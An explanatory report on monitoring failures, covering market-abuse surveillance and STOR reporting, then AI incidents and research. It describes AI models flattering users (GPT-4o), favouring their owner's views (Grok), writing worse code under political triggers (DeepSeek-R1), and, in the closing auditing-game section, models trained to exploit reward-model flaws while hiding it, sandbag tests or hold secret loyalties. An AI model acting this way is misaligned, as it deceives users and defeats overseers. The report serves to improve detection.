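Some firms use the same price-change threshold for very different investments. The FCA's examples are a share on AIM (London's market for smaller companies), a share in the FTSE 100 index of the largest companies, a government bond and a corporate bond. The size of a notable price change is usually quite different for each. The table shows the effect of a common 3% threshold, using invented volatilities and assuming daily price changes follow a bell curve over 250 trading days.

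| | Standard deviation of daily price changes | Days a year above 3% | Threshold at three standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bond | 0.3% | 0 | 0.9% |
| FTSE 100 share | 1.5% | 11 | 4.5% |
| AIM share | 5% | 137 | 15% |

The common threshold flags the AIM share on more than half of all days and never flags the bond. With the thresholds in the last column, each investment would produce about two alerts every three years. Extreme price moves happen more often than a bell curve predicts, so a team would do better to set each investment's threshold from its actual history.

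Clients also differ in how much they usually trade. A limit of £1 million per order might flag a pension fund every day but would never flag a private client who usually buys £2,000 of shares and suddenly buys £40,000. Comparing each client's orders with their own past orders solves this, unless the client has been manipulating prices from the start, because the baseline then includes the manipulation.

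Comparison with a peer group can expose such a client. A market maker, which continually offers both to buy and to sell, may cancel nearly all its orders, so it makes sense to compare it with other market makers. The group must be large enough. In a group of 500 clients, five are in the top 1%, but a group of 20 gives little idea of where the top 1% begins. Peer comparison also fails if the whole group misbehaves. On Nasdaq in the early 1990s, a dealer who avoided quoting prices in odd eighths of a dollar looked like every other dealer. Similarly, comparing a language model only with competing models would miss a slant they all picked up from the same text.

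Markets Media warns that a firm may break the Market Abuse Regulation if it assumes that alert settings that suit its competitors also suit its own business. Many firms buy their alerts from software companies, but the FCA still expects the firms to understand how those alerts work. Four years after the FCA criticised uniform thresholds, its *Wholesale Markets Regulatory Priorities* (2026) still lists ineffective calibration and weak testing of surveillance models among the gaps at some firms.

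### Testing above and below the threshold

A team can estimate what a threshold misses by reviewing a random sample of cases that fell just short of it. Suppose that 3,000 times a year, an account meets the alert's other conditions but has only 20% to 30% of one side of the book. The team reviews 200 of these cases and finds that four, or 2%, deserve escalation. This suggests that the alert misses about 60 such cases a year. Because the estimate is based on only four cases, the true number could plausibly be from about 16 to 150.

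Lowering the threshold to 20% would then cost about 50 reviews for each additional case worth escalating.

The team can also sample alerts just above the threshold. If none of 200 deserves escalation, the threshold may be too low, although a sample of that size could contain none even if up to about 1.5% of these alerts deserved it.

Threshold testing can improve an alert's settings, but it can't reveal a practice the alert wasn't designed to detect. For example, testing a cancellation threshold won't reveal a manipulator who doesn't place orders intending to cancel them. A random sample of all trading could include an unknown practice, but it rarely would. If one trading episode in 10,000 is manipulative, a random sample of 200 episodes has about a 2% chance of including any manipulation. Threshold testing also doesn't help when an alert fails silently because it never receives the data.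 The FCA's *Market Watch 79* (2024) covers this problem and a review of how firms test their front-running alerts.

### FINRA's surveillance across exchanges

Someone who places deceptive orders on one exchange and trades on another may look harmless to both exchanges. FINRA can link the orders to the trades. Cook explains in *Advancing FINRA's Mission With AI* that FINRA monitors trading for 26 self-regulatory organisations that run 35 US stock and options exchanges.

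In July 2018, FINRA was processing roughly 60 billion market events a day, including orders, changes, cancellations and trades (FINRA, 2018). By January 2022 it was processing more than 200 billion a day. In April 2026 its head of complex investigations told Congress that the daily average was a little under a trillion (Smith, 2026, *Statement of Bryan Smith*).

FINRA used to search these records mainly with written rules. In the FINRA interview *Deep Learning* (2022), staff members Susan Tibbs and C.K. Chow describe how it replaced 11 of the rule-based patterns with eight deep-learning models. Deep learning trains a network of simple calculations on examples labelled by people until its outputs match those labels. FINRA's data scientists turned market data into charts in which a person could recognise suspicious trading, reasoning that a network good at recognising images could learn to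 do the same. Staff still review everything the models flag.

Chow listed several difficulties. FINRA had few confirmed examples of some kinds of manipulation, so his team had to find more or construct them. Testing was also harder. A tester can read the code for a written rule and check that it does what the rule requires, but a trained network contains no rules to check. During the project, FINRA also moved the models to a new, more detailed national database of orders. This changed the outputs, so the team had to adjust the models. Alert counts can therefore jump when the data change, even if traders behave as before.

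Tibbs and Chow expected the models to be more flexible and efficient, but they gave no detection or false-positive rates, so the interview doesn't show how much better the models were than the rules.

### Small manipulations in quiet periods

FINRA's best example of finding something it had long missed is "mini-manipulation", in which a trader moves a share price slightly to profit from options on the same share. Suppose a trader holds 2,000 call options contracts, each covering 100 shares, and the option price moves half as much as the share price. During a few minutes of light trading, the trader buys 3,000 shares, pushes the price up by five cents, and sells the options for 2.5 cents more per share, gaining $5,000. Even if the trader overpaid by five cents for every share, the loss on the shares is only $150.

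The SEC discussed mini manipulation in a 1978 report on options. Markets Media's *Finra Taps AI to Stop 'Mini Manipulation'* (2018) quotes Gene DeMaio, a senior FINRA official, as saying that FINRA found few violations for years. After FINRA rebuilt its surveillance systems, it began to receive more and more alerts.

DeMaio said that manipulators had targeted some of the most heavily traded shares during quieter parts of the day. Some firms had assumed that nobody could manipulate a share above a certain trading volume. A share that trades millions of times a day may have few orders in its book for several minutes, so a daily average is the wrong baseline. Comparing each period with the same time on other days would be more useful.

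More alerts do not prove that manipulation increased, but FINRA also identified variations on the practice. Some traders manipulated the share price and then spoofed the options market. Others placed layered share orders that they never meant to execute, and obtained a good price for an option without buying shares.

This is evidence that better tools can find new forms of a known practice. It is weaker evidence for unsupervised anomaly detection, which looks for unusual behaviour without labelled examples, because FINRA's deep-learning models were trained on examples that people had chosen. In 2022, Tibbs said that FINRA was exploring better tools for clustering, an unsupervised method that groups similar behaviour so that unusual cases stand out. Neither interview contains a claim that such a method has discovered a new kind of manipulation.

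People often supply the first example of a new kind of manipulation. Chow said that exchanges, firms and other regulators report suspicious trading to FINRA. Some of these reports are uninteresting, but FINRA can add the useful cases to its training data. Previously, it had to work out how to rewrite a rule. In 2025 a brokerage firm contacted FINRA about unusual and possibly illicit proceeds. Smith told Congress that FINRA passed the information to federal investigators, who seized over $200 million and later indicted seven people for inflating a share price and selling to investors they had recruited on social media.

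### Schemes spread over days and accounts

FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) criticises firms that do not look in their reviews for patterns over a long enough period, such as several days, or across customers and alert types. The other failings it lists are thresholds that are too high or too low, late reviews, too few trained reviewers, and not recording what reviewers found.

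Suppose an account triggers alerts for marking the close on Monday, matched trades on Wednesday and layering on Friday. If a manipulative account is four times as likely as an innocent one to trigger each alert, any one of them raises the probability of manipulation from a base rate of 0.1% to only about 0.4%. An analyst who considers them separately might reasonably close all three. Together, they raise the probability to about 6% if they are independent. The true figure is likely to be lower, because an honest account that trades heavily tends to trigger all kinds of alerts.

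Splitting a scheme across several accounts has a similar effect. If account A had divided its 15,000-share bid equally among five accounts, each would have held less than 9% of the buying side. A broker can add the five bids together only if it knows the accounts are linked, perhaps because they share an address or a source of money, or always trade at the same moment.

FINRA describes such accounts in "pump-and-dump" schemes, in which fraudsters drive up the price of a small company's shares and sell to the people they have persuaded to buy. One person may fund and control many accounts in other people's names. Before the price rises, those accounts may transfer their shares to an omnibus account, which a foreign institution holds on behalf of many customers, so the US broker sees only the institution. FINRA now sees these schemes less often when a company first lists its shares and more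 often months later, when an alert that covers only new listings would no longer apply.

Manipulators who spread their trading across accounts and days can stay below the alert thresholds of a firm that reviews one account and one day at a time, whether or not they mean to. FINRA does not claim that they do this to avoid alerts, and they may just want to buy shares without moving the price too soon.

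### From first review to STOR

An analyst who receives an alert looks for an innocent explanation, such as a published news story or a client's long-standing strategy. The FCA found that some firms told analysts to look for signs of market abuse without explaining what those signs were or what information to use. It also found that analysts sometimes closed alerts they should have escalated. Other firms escalated a possible insider-dealing case only if there was an obvious link between the client and the company or the source of the information. Such a link strengthens suspicion, but the FCA says its absence may not be enough to close the alert.

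Some firms relied on their traders and salespeople to notice abuse. These employees know the clients and the market well, but they may earn money from the clients they are supposed to report, and they might warn them. An independent compliance team has less financial interest in the clients and less reason to warn them.

A firm must send a STOR without delay once it has a reasonable suspicion, which is far less than proof. The FCA will not advise firms on whether to report a particular case, and its guidance does not define "without delay" in days. A firm that reasonably suspects its own employee must report without waiting to finish a disciplinary investigation, and can send further information later. Firms must also take care not to tell the suspect, or anyone else who does not need to know, because a suspect who knew could destroy evidence or stop trading before investigators understood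 the scheme.

The STOR has to explain the grounds for suspicion, and the firm can attach trading data and charts. When a case is not quite suspicious enough to report, some firms still write it up in the same detail and call it a "near miss". In Behavox's *Not Suspicious Enough*, a head of market conduct explains that FCA supervisors use these files to check that a firm is doing something. The files matter most when a firm sends few STORs, because they help show whether its team is looking carefully and finding little to report, or isn't looking.

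A firm may lack full information about strange trading because it wasn't involved. In that case, it can send the FCA a market observation instead of a STOR. Financial Institutions News (2026) reports that the FCA received 302 market observations in 2025, nearly 200 of them about manipulation. Manipulation makes up a much larger share of market observations than of STORs, perhaps because other traders can see orders but not inside information.

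The FCA assesses every STOR and aims to finish this triage within 30 days, according to its *Information on number suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) received by UKFIU* (2025). It then usually closes the case or opens a preliminary review to gather more information, and it may pass the report to a foreign regulator. The average time from receipt to closure or the end of any preliminary review was 122 days in 2022, 57 in 2023 and 80 in 2024. Any full investigation comes after that and can take years.

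The FCA gives firms general feedback through newsletters, questionnaires and visits. Unless a firm also learns what became of its own STORs, it can calculate how many alerts its analysts escalated but not how many of the escalated cases were really abuse.

### What the STOR figures show

The FCA received 3,806 STORs in 2025, of which 82% concerned insider dealing. Adding up its monthly figures gives this breakdown:

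| | Insider dealing | Manipulation | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 2,969 | 449 | 3 | 3,421 |
| Commodities | 24 | 163 | 0 | 187 |
| Bonds and other fixed income | 131 | 42 | 0 | 173 |
| Foreign exchange | 0 | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Total | 3,124 | 679 | 3 | 3,806 |

These figures count reports, and several reports may concern the same case of abuse. Of the 163 reports of commodity manipulation, 43 arrived in November and between 3 and 16 in every other month, so a single event or firm may have produced many of them. Insider dealing may also dominate the figures partly because it is easy to search for, since surveillance teams can use company announcements to decide where to look. ACA Group's *The FCA Calls for Proactive Surveillance and Timely STOR Submissions* mentions underreporting in fixed income and foreign exchange.

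The total was 5,926 in 2018 (MoneyAge, *FCA records fewer suspicious reports during 2019*) and has since fallen by 36%. Between 2024 and 2025 it fell by 16%, from 4,527 (ACA Group, *Key Trends and Takeaways from the 2024 FCA STOR Compliance Report*). Reports of insider dealing fell by 21% in that year (Hickman & Rose, *Tom Bushnell helps explain 21% drop in insider dealing STORs*, 2026), which implies that other reports rose by roughly a fifth. Fewer reports could mean less abuse, worse detection or more careful reporting. Firms may also have dropped suspicious clients. They closed 357 accounts on suspicion of market abuse in 2024/25, up from 255 the year before (FCA, *Delivering assertive action on market abuse*).

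Few STORs lead to a public penalty. In 2024/25 the FCA charged two people with insider dealing and obtained a confiscation order against a third. In the first year of its next strategy, the FCA fined 12 people a total of £1.77 million for market abuse, and two others received a combined 11 years in prison for insider dealing and money laundering. Dividing these numbers by the thousands of STORs does not give a false-positive rate, because several reports may concern the same person, cases can take years, and a criminal conviction requires much stronger evidence than a STOR. Closing an account may also stop the abuse without any finding of guilt.

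The FCA had 71 preliminary reviews open on 30 September 2025, which gives a rough idea of how many STORs it pursues. If reviews last six months on average and each covers one STOR, the FCA opens about 142 a year, or 4% of the STORs it receives. If they last three months, the share is 7%. Both shares would be higher if reviews often combine several STORs.

Over 70% of market abuse investigations begin with STORs, according to ACA Group. The prosecution of Redinel Korfuzi and others for insider dealing began this way, according to Mishcon de Reya's summary of an FCA speech. Investigators therefore depend on STORs, but the percentage doesn't measure how many STORs are useful. Every investigation could begin with a STOR even if investigators found nothing in most of them.

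STOR statistics can't show what share of the original alerts were false positives, because they leave out the alerts that firms reviewed and closed. In the United States, Smith testified that FINRA referred over 1,300 fraud and insider-trading cases to other authorities in 2024. That figure doesn't measure how well FINRA's alerts perform either, because some of the investigations began with tips and complaints.

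Reports also do not show how much abuse goes unnoticed. The FCA publishes a separate "market cleanliness" statistic, based on abnormal price movements before takeover announcements. It was 8% in 2021, 25% in 2022 and 37.8% in 2024, but a change of method raised the last figure. A measure based on abnormal trading volume stayed between 5.6% and 8% throughout. Leaks, rumours and good guesses can also move prices before a bid, and the FCA treats the cleanliness statistic as only one indicator of possible insider dealing.

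### Defensive reporting

A firm that fears being punished for failing to report may report cases it does not find suspicious. The number of reports in the UK rose by almost 400% between 2007 and 2014, to 1,626, and some people suspected that firms had become "trigger-happy". But the FCA found that fewer than 5% of the 2014 reports failed the test of reasonable suspicion, according to Allen & Overy's *Suspicious transaction reports a warning shot from the FCA*. That test sets a low standard, and a report can meet it without being about real abuse or being useful to an investigator.

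Regulators have also worried about firms reporting too little. The FCA noticed in the same period that some firms reported far less than their peers. ESMA (2019), the EU's markets regulator, welcomed a significant increase in reports but called on national supervisors to make sure that everyone in the market played their part. Comparing firms by their number of reports can encourage defensive reporting, because a firm can move closer to the average by lowering its standard of suspicion instead of improving its alerts.

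The recent decline in STORs is not evidence that defensive reporting is getting worse, although the FCA fined firms over £17 million in three years for weak controls against market abuse. STORs differ from the reports in Takáts's crying-wolf model, which are too short to convey what a bank knows and which nobody can check afterwards. A STOR includes reasons and trading data, and supervisors can inspect a firm's near misses, so the FCA can tell weak reports from strong ones more easily than the government in the model can, but it still has to read them all.

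## Cases in which monitoring missed the problem

A well-chosen alert threshold is useless if the alert never receives the trading orders it should check, or if nobody investigates the cases it flags. Most of the known failures are documented in regulators' orders and companies' own explanations. They are a skewed sample because they exclude failures that nobody noticed.

The monitoring failed at different stages. In a coverage failure, it never examined the relevant activity. In a logic failure, it applied the wrong test to that activity. In a follow-up failure, people received a good warning but did not pursue it properly.

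### Data that never arrived

In *Market Watch 79*, the FCA describes three unnamed firms. Firm A bought a surveillance system whose insider-dealing alert needed both a large price move and a news story. Nobody had switched on the news feed, so the alert could not go off for over three years. The firm had skipped the tests that would have revealed this, and it found out only when the FCA asked about some suspicious trading that it had not reported.

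The lack of alerts was evidence of the fault. If a working alert goes off twice a month on average, the chance of a month with no alerts is about 14%, and of three such months in a row about 0.25%. A rule to investigate any alert that had not gone off for three months would have exposed the fault years earlier. The rule would not help with an alert that normally goes off once a year.

Firm C let some clients connect directly to a trading venue. It believed that a separate feed was sending all their orders to its surveillance system every day, but the system did not receive them, and the firm did not notice for several years. Alerts on the rest of its business kept arriving as usual, which may have reassured the firm. The FCA does not say who discovered the gap, but it has seen similar gaps at other firms.

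The CFTC's *In the Matter of J.P. Morgan Securities LLC* (2024), an order from the US derivatives regulator, describes gaps in JPMorgan's surveillance of at least 30 trading venues, some dating back to 2014 or earlier. On one US exchange, the bank failed to monitor billions of order messages from 2014 to 2021, more than 99% of the total. According to JPMorgan, most of the unmonitored messages came from three algorithmic trading firms that used its access to the exchange.

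The bank checked every quarter that some of its order and trade data were complete, but it exempted data that came directly from exchanges because it considered an exchange a "golden source". Accurate data can get lost between the exchange and the surveillance system.

In September 2020 JPMorgan settled charges that it had spoofed metals and government-bond futures and supervised its business poorly. It told the CFTC at the time that its systems monitored more than 40 exchanges and that it had refined its spoofing alerts. The bank says it did not yet know about the gaps in its surveillance data. Its staff found them in June 2021 while connecting a new exchange. The spoofing case had not led anyone to check whether the data were arriving.

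In March 2024, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) fined JPMorgan $250 million and the Federal Reserve fined it $98.2 million, according to a statement by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC added $200 million in May but let the bank offset half of that against the other fines, for a total of about $448 million. These penalties were for failing to monitor. The CFTC's order does not identify any manipulation that escaped notice, but it required JPMorgan to go back and look for any. PYMNTS's *OCC Clears JPMorgan Chase After Trade Surveillance Program Upgrade* reports that the OCC ended its order on 30 March 2026.

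### Good alerts from faulty code

Firm B wrote its own alert for insider dealing in corporate bonds. The alert was supposed to go off if a bond's price moved by a set percentage within a set period after a trade. Because of a coding mistake, it went off only if the firm also traded the bond on the day the price moved. If a client bought a bond on Monday and its price jumped on Wednesday, the alert did not go off unless Firm B traded that bond on Wednesday.

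For a bond that the firm trades on 95% of days, the mistake would suppress only about 5% of alerts. For one that it trades on 5% of days, it would suppress about 95%. (Trading usually picks up when prices jump, so the real losses were probably smaller.)

The fault was in the alert's original design and lasted several years. The alert produced a reasonable number of good cases, some of which became STORs, so the firm assumed that it worked. The fault hardly affected the alert's precision, but it made the detection rate very low for rarely traded bonds. The compliance team discovered it when front-office staff reported a suspicious trade that had triggered no alert. Firms can test their alerts by checking whether they went off for cases reported by other routes.

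In 2023 the FCA examined how nine investment banks tested their front-running alerts. Most tested them in some way every year, but about half focused on calibration, and banks often checked the logic, code and data less frequently. Calibration would not have fixed any of the three firms' problems. The FCA acknowledges that it looked at only one type of alert at a few banks.

### The warnings about Madoff

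Bernard Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying investors with other investors' money while pretending to trade on their behalf. He confessed in December 2008. *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz* (Kotz, 2009) summarises the SEC inspector general's investigation into why the agency had missed the fraud. The SEC had received six substantive complaints since June 1992, knew of two sceptical press articles from 2001, and had carried out two investigations and three examinations.

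The SEC received detailed complaints about Madoff, including one submitted in different versions in 2000, 2001 and 2005. The last version listed about 30 warning signs, such as impossibly steady returns. In 2004 SEC examiners found internal e-mails in which another firm's staff worked out that Madoff could not be trading options as he claimed. They reasoned that the exchanges did not have enough volume and that no private counterparty could plausibly have taken the other side.

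The SEC's examinations of Madoff in 2004 and 2005 concentrated on front-running, a familiar offence that requires real trades, even though the complaints had raised doubts about whether he was trading at all. Two SEC offices were conducting almost identical examinations without knowing about each other until Madoff told one team about the other.

The best test was to compare Madoff's claims with somebody else's records, and the SEC came close several times:

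- In 1992 it wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which keeps central records of share ownership, but it got them from Madoff instead of from the company.
- In one of the later examinations, staff drafted a request for trading data to the NASD but never sent it, because the data would have taken too long to review.
- In the other, a financial institution that Madoff had named as clearing his trades replied that his account showed no activity for the period. An assistant director did not follow this up.
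- In 2006 Madoff gave investigators his account number at the Depository Trust Company. Hedge Fund Law Blog's *SEC’s Madoff Investigation = Stunning Failure* reprints a passage in which he recalls expecting them to call the company on Monday and expose him. Nobody called.

Kotz started from a known fraud, and his testimony does not show how many equally alarming complaints about other people were mistaken. The staff's scepticism may therefore have been more reasonable than it now looks. The records were still worth requesting, because even a one-in-1,000 chance of stopping a $1 billion fraud is worth $1 million, far more than the request would cost. Private investors with no legal powers noticed the same warning signs and stayed away.

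The SEC's failed examinations also did harm, because Madoff cited them to reassure hesitant investors. A model developer could likewise give customers false reassurance by citing an audit that never tested the relevant conversations.

### Who brings fraud to light

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The three economists read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first prompted the fraud's exposure. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal* rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called the whistleblower. They later used Arthur Andersen's collapse to estimate hidden fraud.

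Of the 152 frauds in the sample that companies' own governance had not brought to light, employees revealed 17%, short-sellers 14.5%, the media 13%, and regulators of particular industries 13%. Auditors revealed about 10% and the SEC 7%.

Employees and industry regulators come across evidence of fraud in their normal work, whereas an outsider has to search for it. Financial rewards also encourage reporting. People who report fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In health care, where claims for these rewards are common, employees revealed 41% of frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

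People who reveal fraud usually suffer for it. Of the employees the press named, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost responsibilities. Half of the auditors who revealed a fraud lost the client within about a year, compared with about 15% of auditors whose client's fraud came to light another way.

These shares do not measure how well each group monitors companies. Auditors may prevent frauds or stop them early, and neither would appear in the data. An employee may also have secretly tipped off a journalist who got the credit. Auditors' share rose from 6% to 24% after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, so it depends heavily on what the rules require and the public expects of them.

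### Grok's altered instructions

In February 2025, users of the social network X noticed a new instruction in the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk, who owns xAI, or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports the company's explanation that an employee who had come from OpenAI added the instruction without asking anyone. xAI removed it after users complained, and said that Musk had not been involved.

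Of the Grok incidents, this one came closest to a planted preference, because the instruction protected two named people and, by xAI's account, nobody had approved it. xAI let users read the system prompt, so the instruction did not stay hidden for long. An xAI co-founder said the system was working as it should, but xAI's own controls had failed to stop the change, and it was discovered only because volunteers read the prompt.

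They did so again three months later. In the early hours of 14 May, somebody changed Grok's prompt, and it began to make political claims about "white genocide". The behaviour lasted several hours (Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* describes the episode). xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", according to The Decoder. The change had bypassed the company's review process, and xAI promised to publish its prompts and stop employees from changing them without a review. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* adds that xAI planned a round-the-clock team to deal with bad answers that its automated systems missed.

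Publishing Grok's prompts did not prevent the next incident. Czopek (2025) reported that xAI updated the public instructions over the 4 July weekend to tell Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims. Within days Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X, and xAI blamed a faulty update. Whatever the cause, people who can read a prompt may still be unable to predict how a model will respond to it.

The new Grok 4 then showed that a model can favour a person's views without any such instruction. Willison (2025, *Grok*) asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. It searched X for Musk's posts about the conflict and answered "Israel". Willison found no mention of Musk in the system prompt or in the instructions for the search tool. He guessed that the model could identify Musk as xAI's owner and so looked up his opinion when asked for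 its own. xAI gave a similar explanation four days later and added an instruction not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs.

When Willison changed the question from whom Grok supported to whom "one" should support, Grok searched more broadly and wrote a long comparison of both sides. Another user asked the original question and saw Grok search for its own earlier statements, then answer "Palestine". A single test could therefore have missed the behaviour. Users noticed it because Grok displayed its searches. They would have had much less evidence if the model had learned Musk's views in training and repeated them without searching.

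### A GPT-4o update that passed its tests

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour should have been easier to catch than a secret loyalty, because nobody had planted it or tried to hide it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the update anyway. Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers. Its release process had no test for sycophancy, even though its researchers were working on related problems.

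One of the checks was also too similar to the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI then judged the result partly by whether users liked it. A planted preference that pleased users, such as praise for a brand many of them already own, could pass the same check.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A secret loyalty that affected few conversations would not produce such a quick reaction.

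### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and early public tests mostly examined whether it would help with crimes or repeat the Chinese government's views. Ten months after the release, the security company CrowdStrike published *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), which tested whether politically sensitive words affected the code R1 wrote.

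CrowdStrike gave R1 50 coding tasks under 121 versions of the system prompt and ran each combination five times. The versions differed only in details that should not affect the code, such as who the customer was. Without these details, 19% of the answers contained serious security flaws. When the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% contained them. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%.

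The Tibet figure is 68 of 250 answers, compared with about 48 of 250 at the baseline. If the answers are independent, the difference is a little over two standard errors, and chance alone would produce about two excesses that large among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike found significant increases for several versions that mentioned Tibet, the Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong, which is better evidence than the single Tibet figure. Another language model graded the code and agreed with a human reviewer on 91% of a sample of 85 answers. If its mistakes were equally common with and without the sensitive words, they would make the real difference look smaller.

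R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always accepted them. It often planned a full answer in its visible reasoning and then refused. CrowdStrike ran the downloadable model without DeepSeek's app, so the refusals must come from the model's weights.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training R1 to comply may have taught it to associate certain groups with bad things. The worse code could then be a side effect, similar to the emergent misalignment in models trained on insecure code. A saboteur would also probably avoid open refusals, since they warn the customer. CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises them on the same page, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but anyone can download R1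 and repeat the test.

Outsiders have continued to find such patterns. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders around the world. If models from several developers do this, the cause is more likely to be shared training text or general caution than one hidden actor. In June 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic was accused of "secret sabotage" because Claude Fable 5 silently limited its capabilities for AI researchers and developers. When a company chooses not to disclose a behaviour, its internal reviewers may approve it, and only outsiders are likely to object.

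### Who noticed first

| Case | Main failure | How long it lasted | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A | Coverage | Over three years | The FCA |
| Firm B | Logic | Several years | Front-office staff |
| Firm C | Coverage | Several years | Not stated |
| JPMorgan | Coverage | At least seven years | Staff connecting a new exchange |
| Madoff | Follow-up | 16 years after the first complaint | Investors and other outsiders |
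| Grok, February 2025 | Coverage (no review of the change) | Briefly | Users |
| Grok, May 2025 | Coverage (change bypassed review) | Several hours | Users |
| Grok 4 | Coverage (no instruction to find) | Days | Users |
| GPT-4o | Coverage and follow-up | About five days | Users and OpenAI staff |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Coverage | Ten months | CrowdStrike |

No automated alert is known to have given the first warning in any of these cases, partly because problems that alerts catch early rarely become public. The model incidents were short mainly because the behaviour was conspicuous and millions of people were using the products. The DeepSeek finding took much longer because a customer who receives one flawed program has no reason to suspect that the word "Tibet" made it worse.

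### Checking that the data arrive

Reconciliation means comparing the records that a monitor received with an independent count of what it should have received. If an exchange counts a million order messages and the surveillance system holds 9,000, the gap is obvious without statistical analysis. The counts should be separate for each venue and order route, because a client connection that carries 2% of a firm's orders could fail completely and the total would fall by only 2%, which might look like a normal fluctuation.

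Reconciliation also requires a complete list of feeds, because nobody reconciles a feed that is missing from the list. The CFTC required an outside consultant to review both JPMorgan's list of trading venues and its reconciliation. According to an OCC release (2024), the bank also had to seek the OCC's clearance before adding new venues.

A model developer can compare the number of conversations its servers handled with the number its monitor processed, broken down by product, language and type of customer. The two counts should come from separate systems, because counts taken from the same faulty log will match even when conversations are missing, just as share records supplied by Madoff would match his story.

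### Injecting known events

An alert can fail even when the data feed is complete. A team can test the whole chain by inserting an artificial case that should trigger an alert and checking that one reaches a reviewer. In trading, the artificial orders have to go into a copy of the data feed, since sending deceptive orders to a live exchange could mislead real traders. The team must also keep a separate record of which orders are artificial so that nobody reports them to the regulator as real.

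At Firm A, a test with an invented news story would have revealed the failure only if the story had come through the news feed. A tester who put the story directly into the alert software would have seen the alert go off and concluded that the system was working. Running the test through the feed every week would have limited the failure to about a week.

The test cases also need to vary in ways that should not affect the result. Firm B's alert would have passed a test with a heavily traded bond and failed one with a bond that the firm did not trade on the day of the price move. CrowdStrike applied the same principle by changing the customer's identity while keeping the coding task the same.

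Testing an alert on enough artificial cases can put a lower limit on its detection rate. If the alert flags all 59 of 59 independent cases, the team can be 95% confident that it catches at least 95% of similar cases, because an alert with a lower detection rate would flag all 59 less than 5% of the time. The result does not extend to other kinds of manipulation.

A developer could test a language model's monitor by inserting conversations with subtly slanted answers into the stream it checks and measuring how many it flags. If reviewers do not know which cases are artificial, the exercise also tests whether they follow up on the flags. An SEC manager could have tested examiners similarly, using a practice file that contained a reply that an account had no trades.

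### Retesting after every change

Regression testing means keeping a set of test cases and rerunning all of them whenever something changes. The FCA asks firms to consider doing this even when the change is to another system that might affect surveillance. A developer should do the same after changing a model's system prompt.

Testing each change separately is not enough. OpenAI said each part of its April update had looked beneficial on its own, but the parts may have caused the sycophancy together. A developer cannot test every combination, since ten changes can be combined in 1,024 ways, but it can test the one it intends to release.

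Repeating tests helps only if they measure the problem. None of OpenAI's old tests measured sycophancy, so rerunning them would not have found it. OpenAI has since added tests for sycophancy to its release process and said that it would let concerns about behaviour block a release even when other figures look good.

### Channels for outsiders

Tests written after an incident help with similar incidents later. To catch problems nobody has anticipated, developers and regulators depend on people who happen to notice something. Those people need access to evidence and someone who will act on what they find.

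Outsiders could investigate Grok and R1 because they could read Grok's prompt and download R1's weights. OpenAI planned to let users volunteer to test some updates and report problems before the general release. These users can notice a change in tone but are unlikely to detect a preference that shows only in conversations with a few officials. A developer's employees would be better placed to know who had altered the training data, but the careers of the employees in the study by Dyck and colleagues suggest that few will speak up without protection or a reward.

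Kotz was considering recommending that the SEC record every tip, along with who decided whether to act on it and why. Someone with experience in the subject would review a tip before the agency dropped it, and staff would interview the sources of credible tips. When a tip alleged fraud, examiners would have to check a sample of trades or balances with an independent third party.

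## Experiments with preferences planted in language models

Nobody can count the hidden preferences that checks on commercial models have missed. In an experiment called an auditing game, the researchers know what there is to find, because one team gives a model a hidden behaviour and another team, which knows little about it, has to find it.

In 2025, Samuel Marks and co-authors ran an experiment that later studies followed. They trained a model to exploit invented flaws in reward models, which are the systems that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. One invented flaw was giving higher scores to answers that mention a country's population in brackets. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of human auditors, whose access to the model varied, identified the hidden objective. Lamerton and Roger report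 that tools for examining the model's internal computations could recover the objective, but direct questioning never did under realistic conditions. The objective served nobody in particular, so it was not a planted preference, but the model hid it as a secretly loyal model would.

In a later game, the hidden behaviour was deliberately underperforming on tests. Auditors who could only exchange messages with the models failed to identify which ones did this.

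### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

Human teams are hard to assemble, and they can't repeat an audit once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is a secret loyalty, a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions. Another is to give only positive feedback to people who say they are researchers at Anthropic. Some of the others, such as flattering every user, don't benefit anyone in particular.

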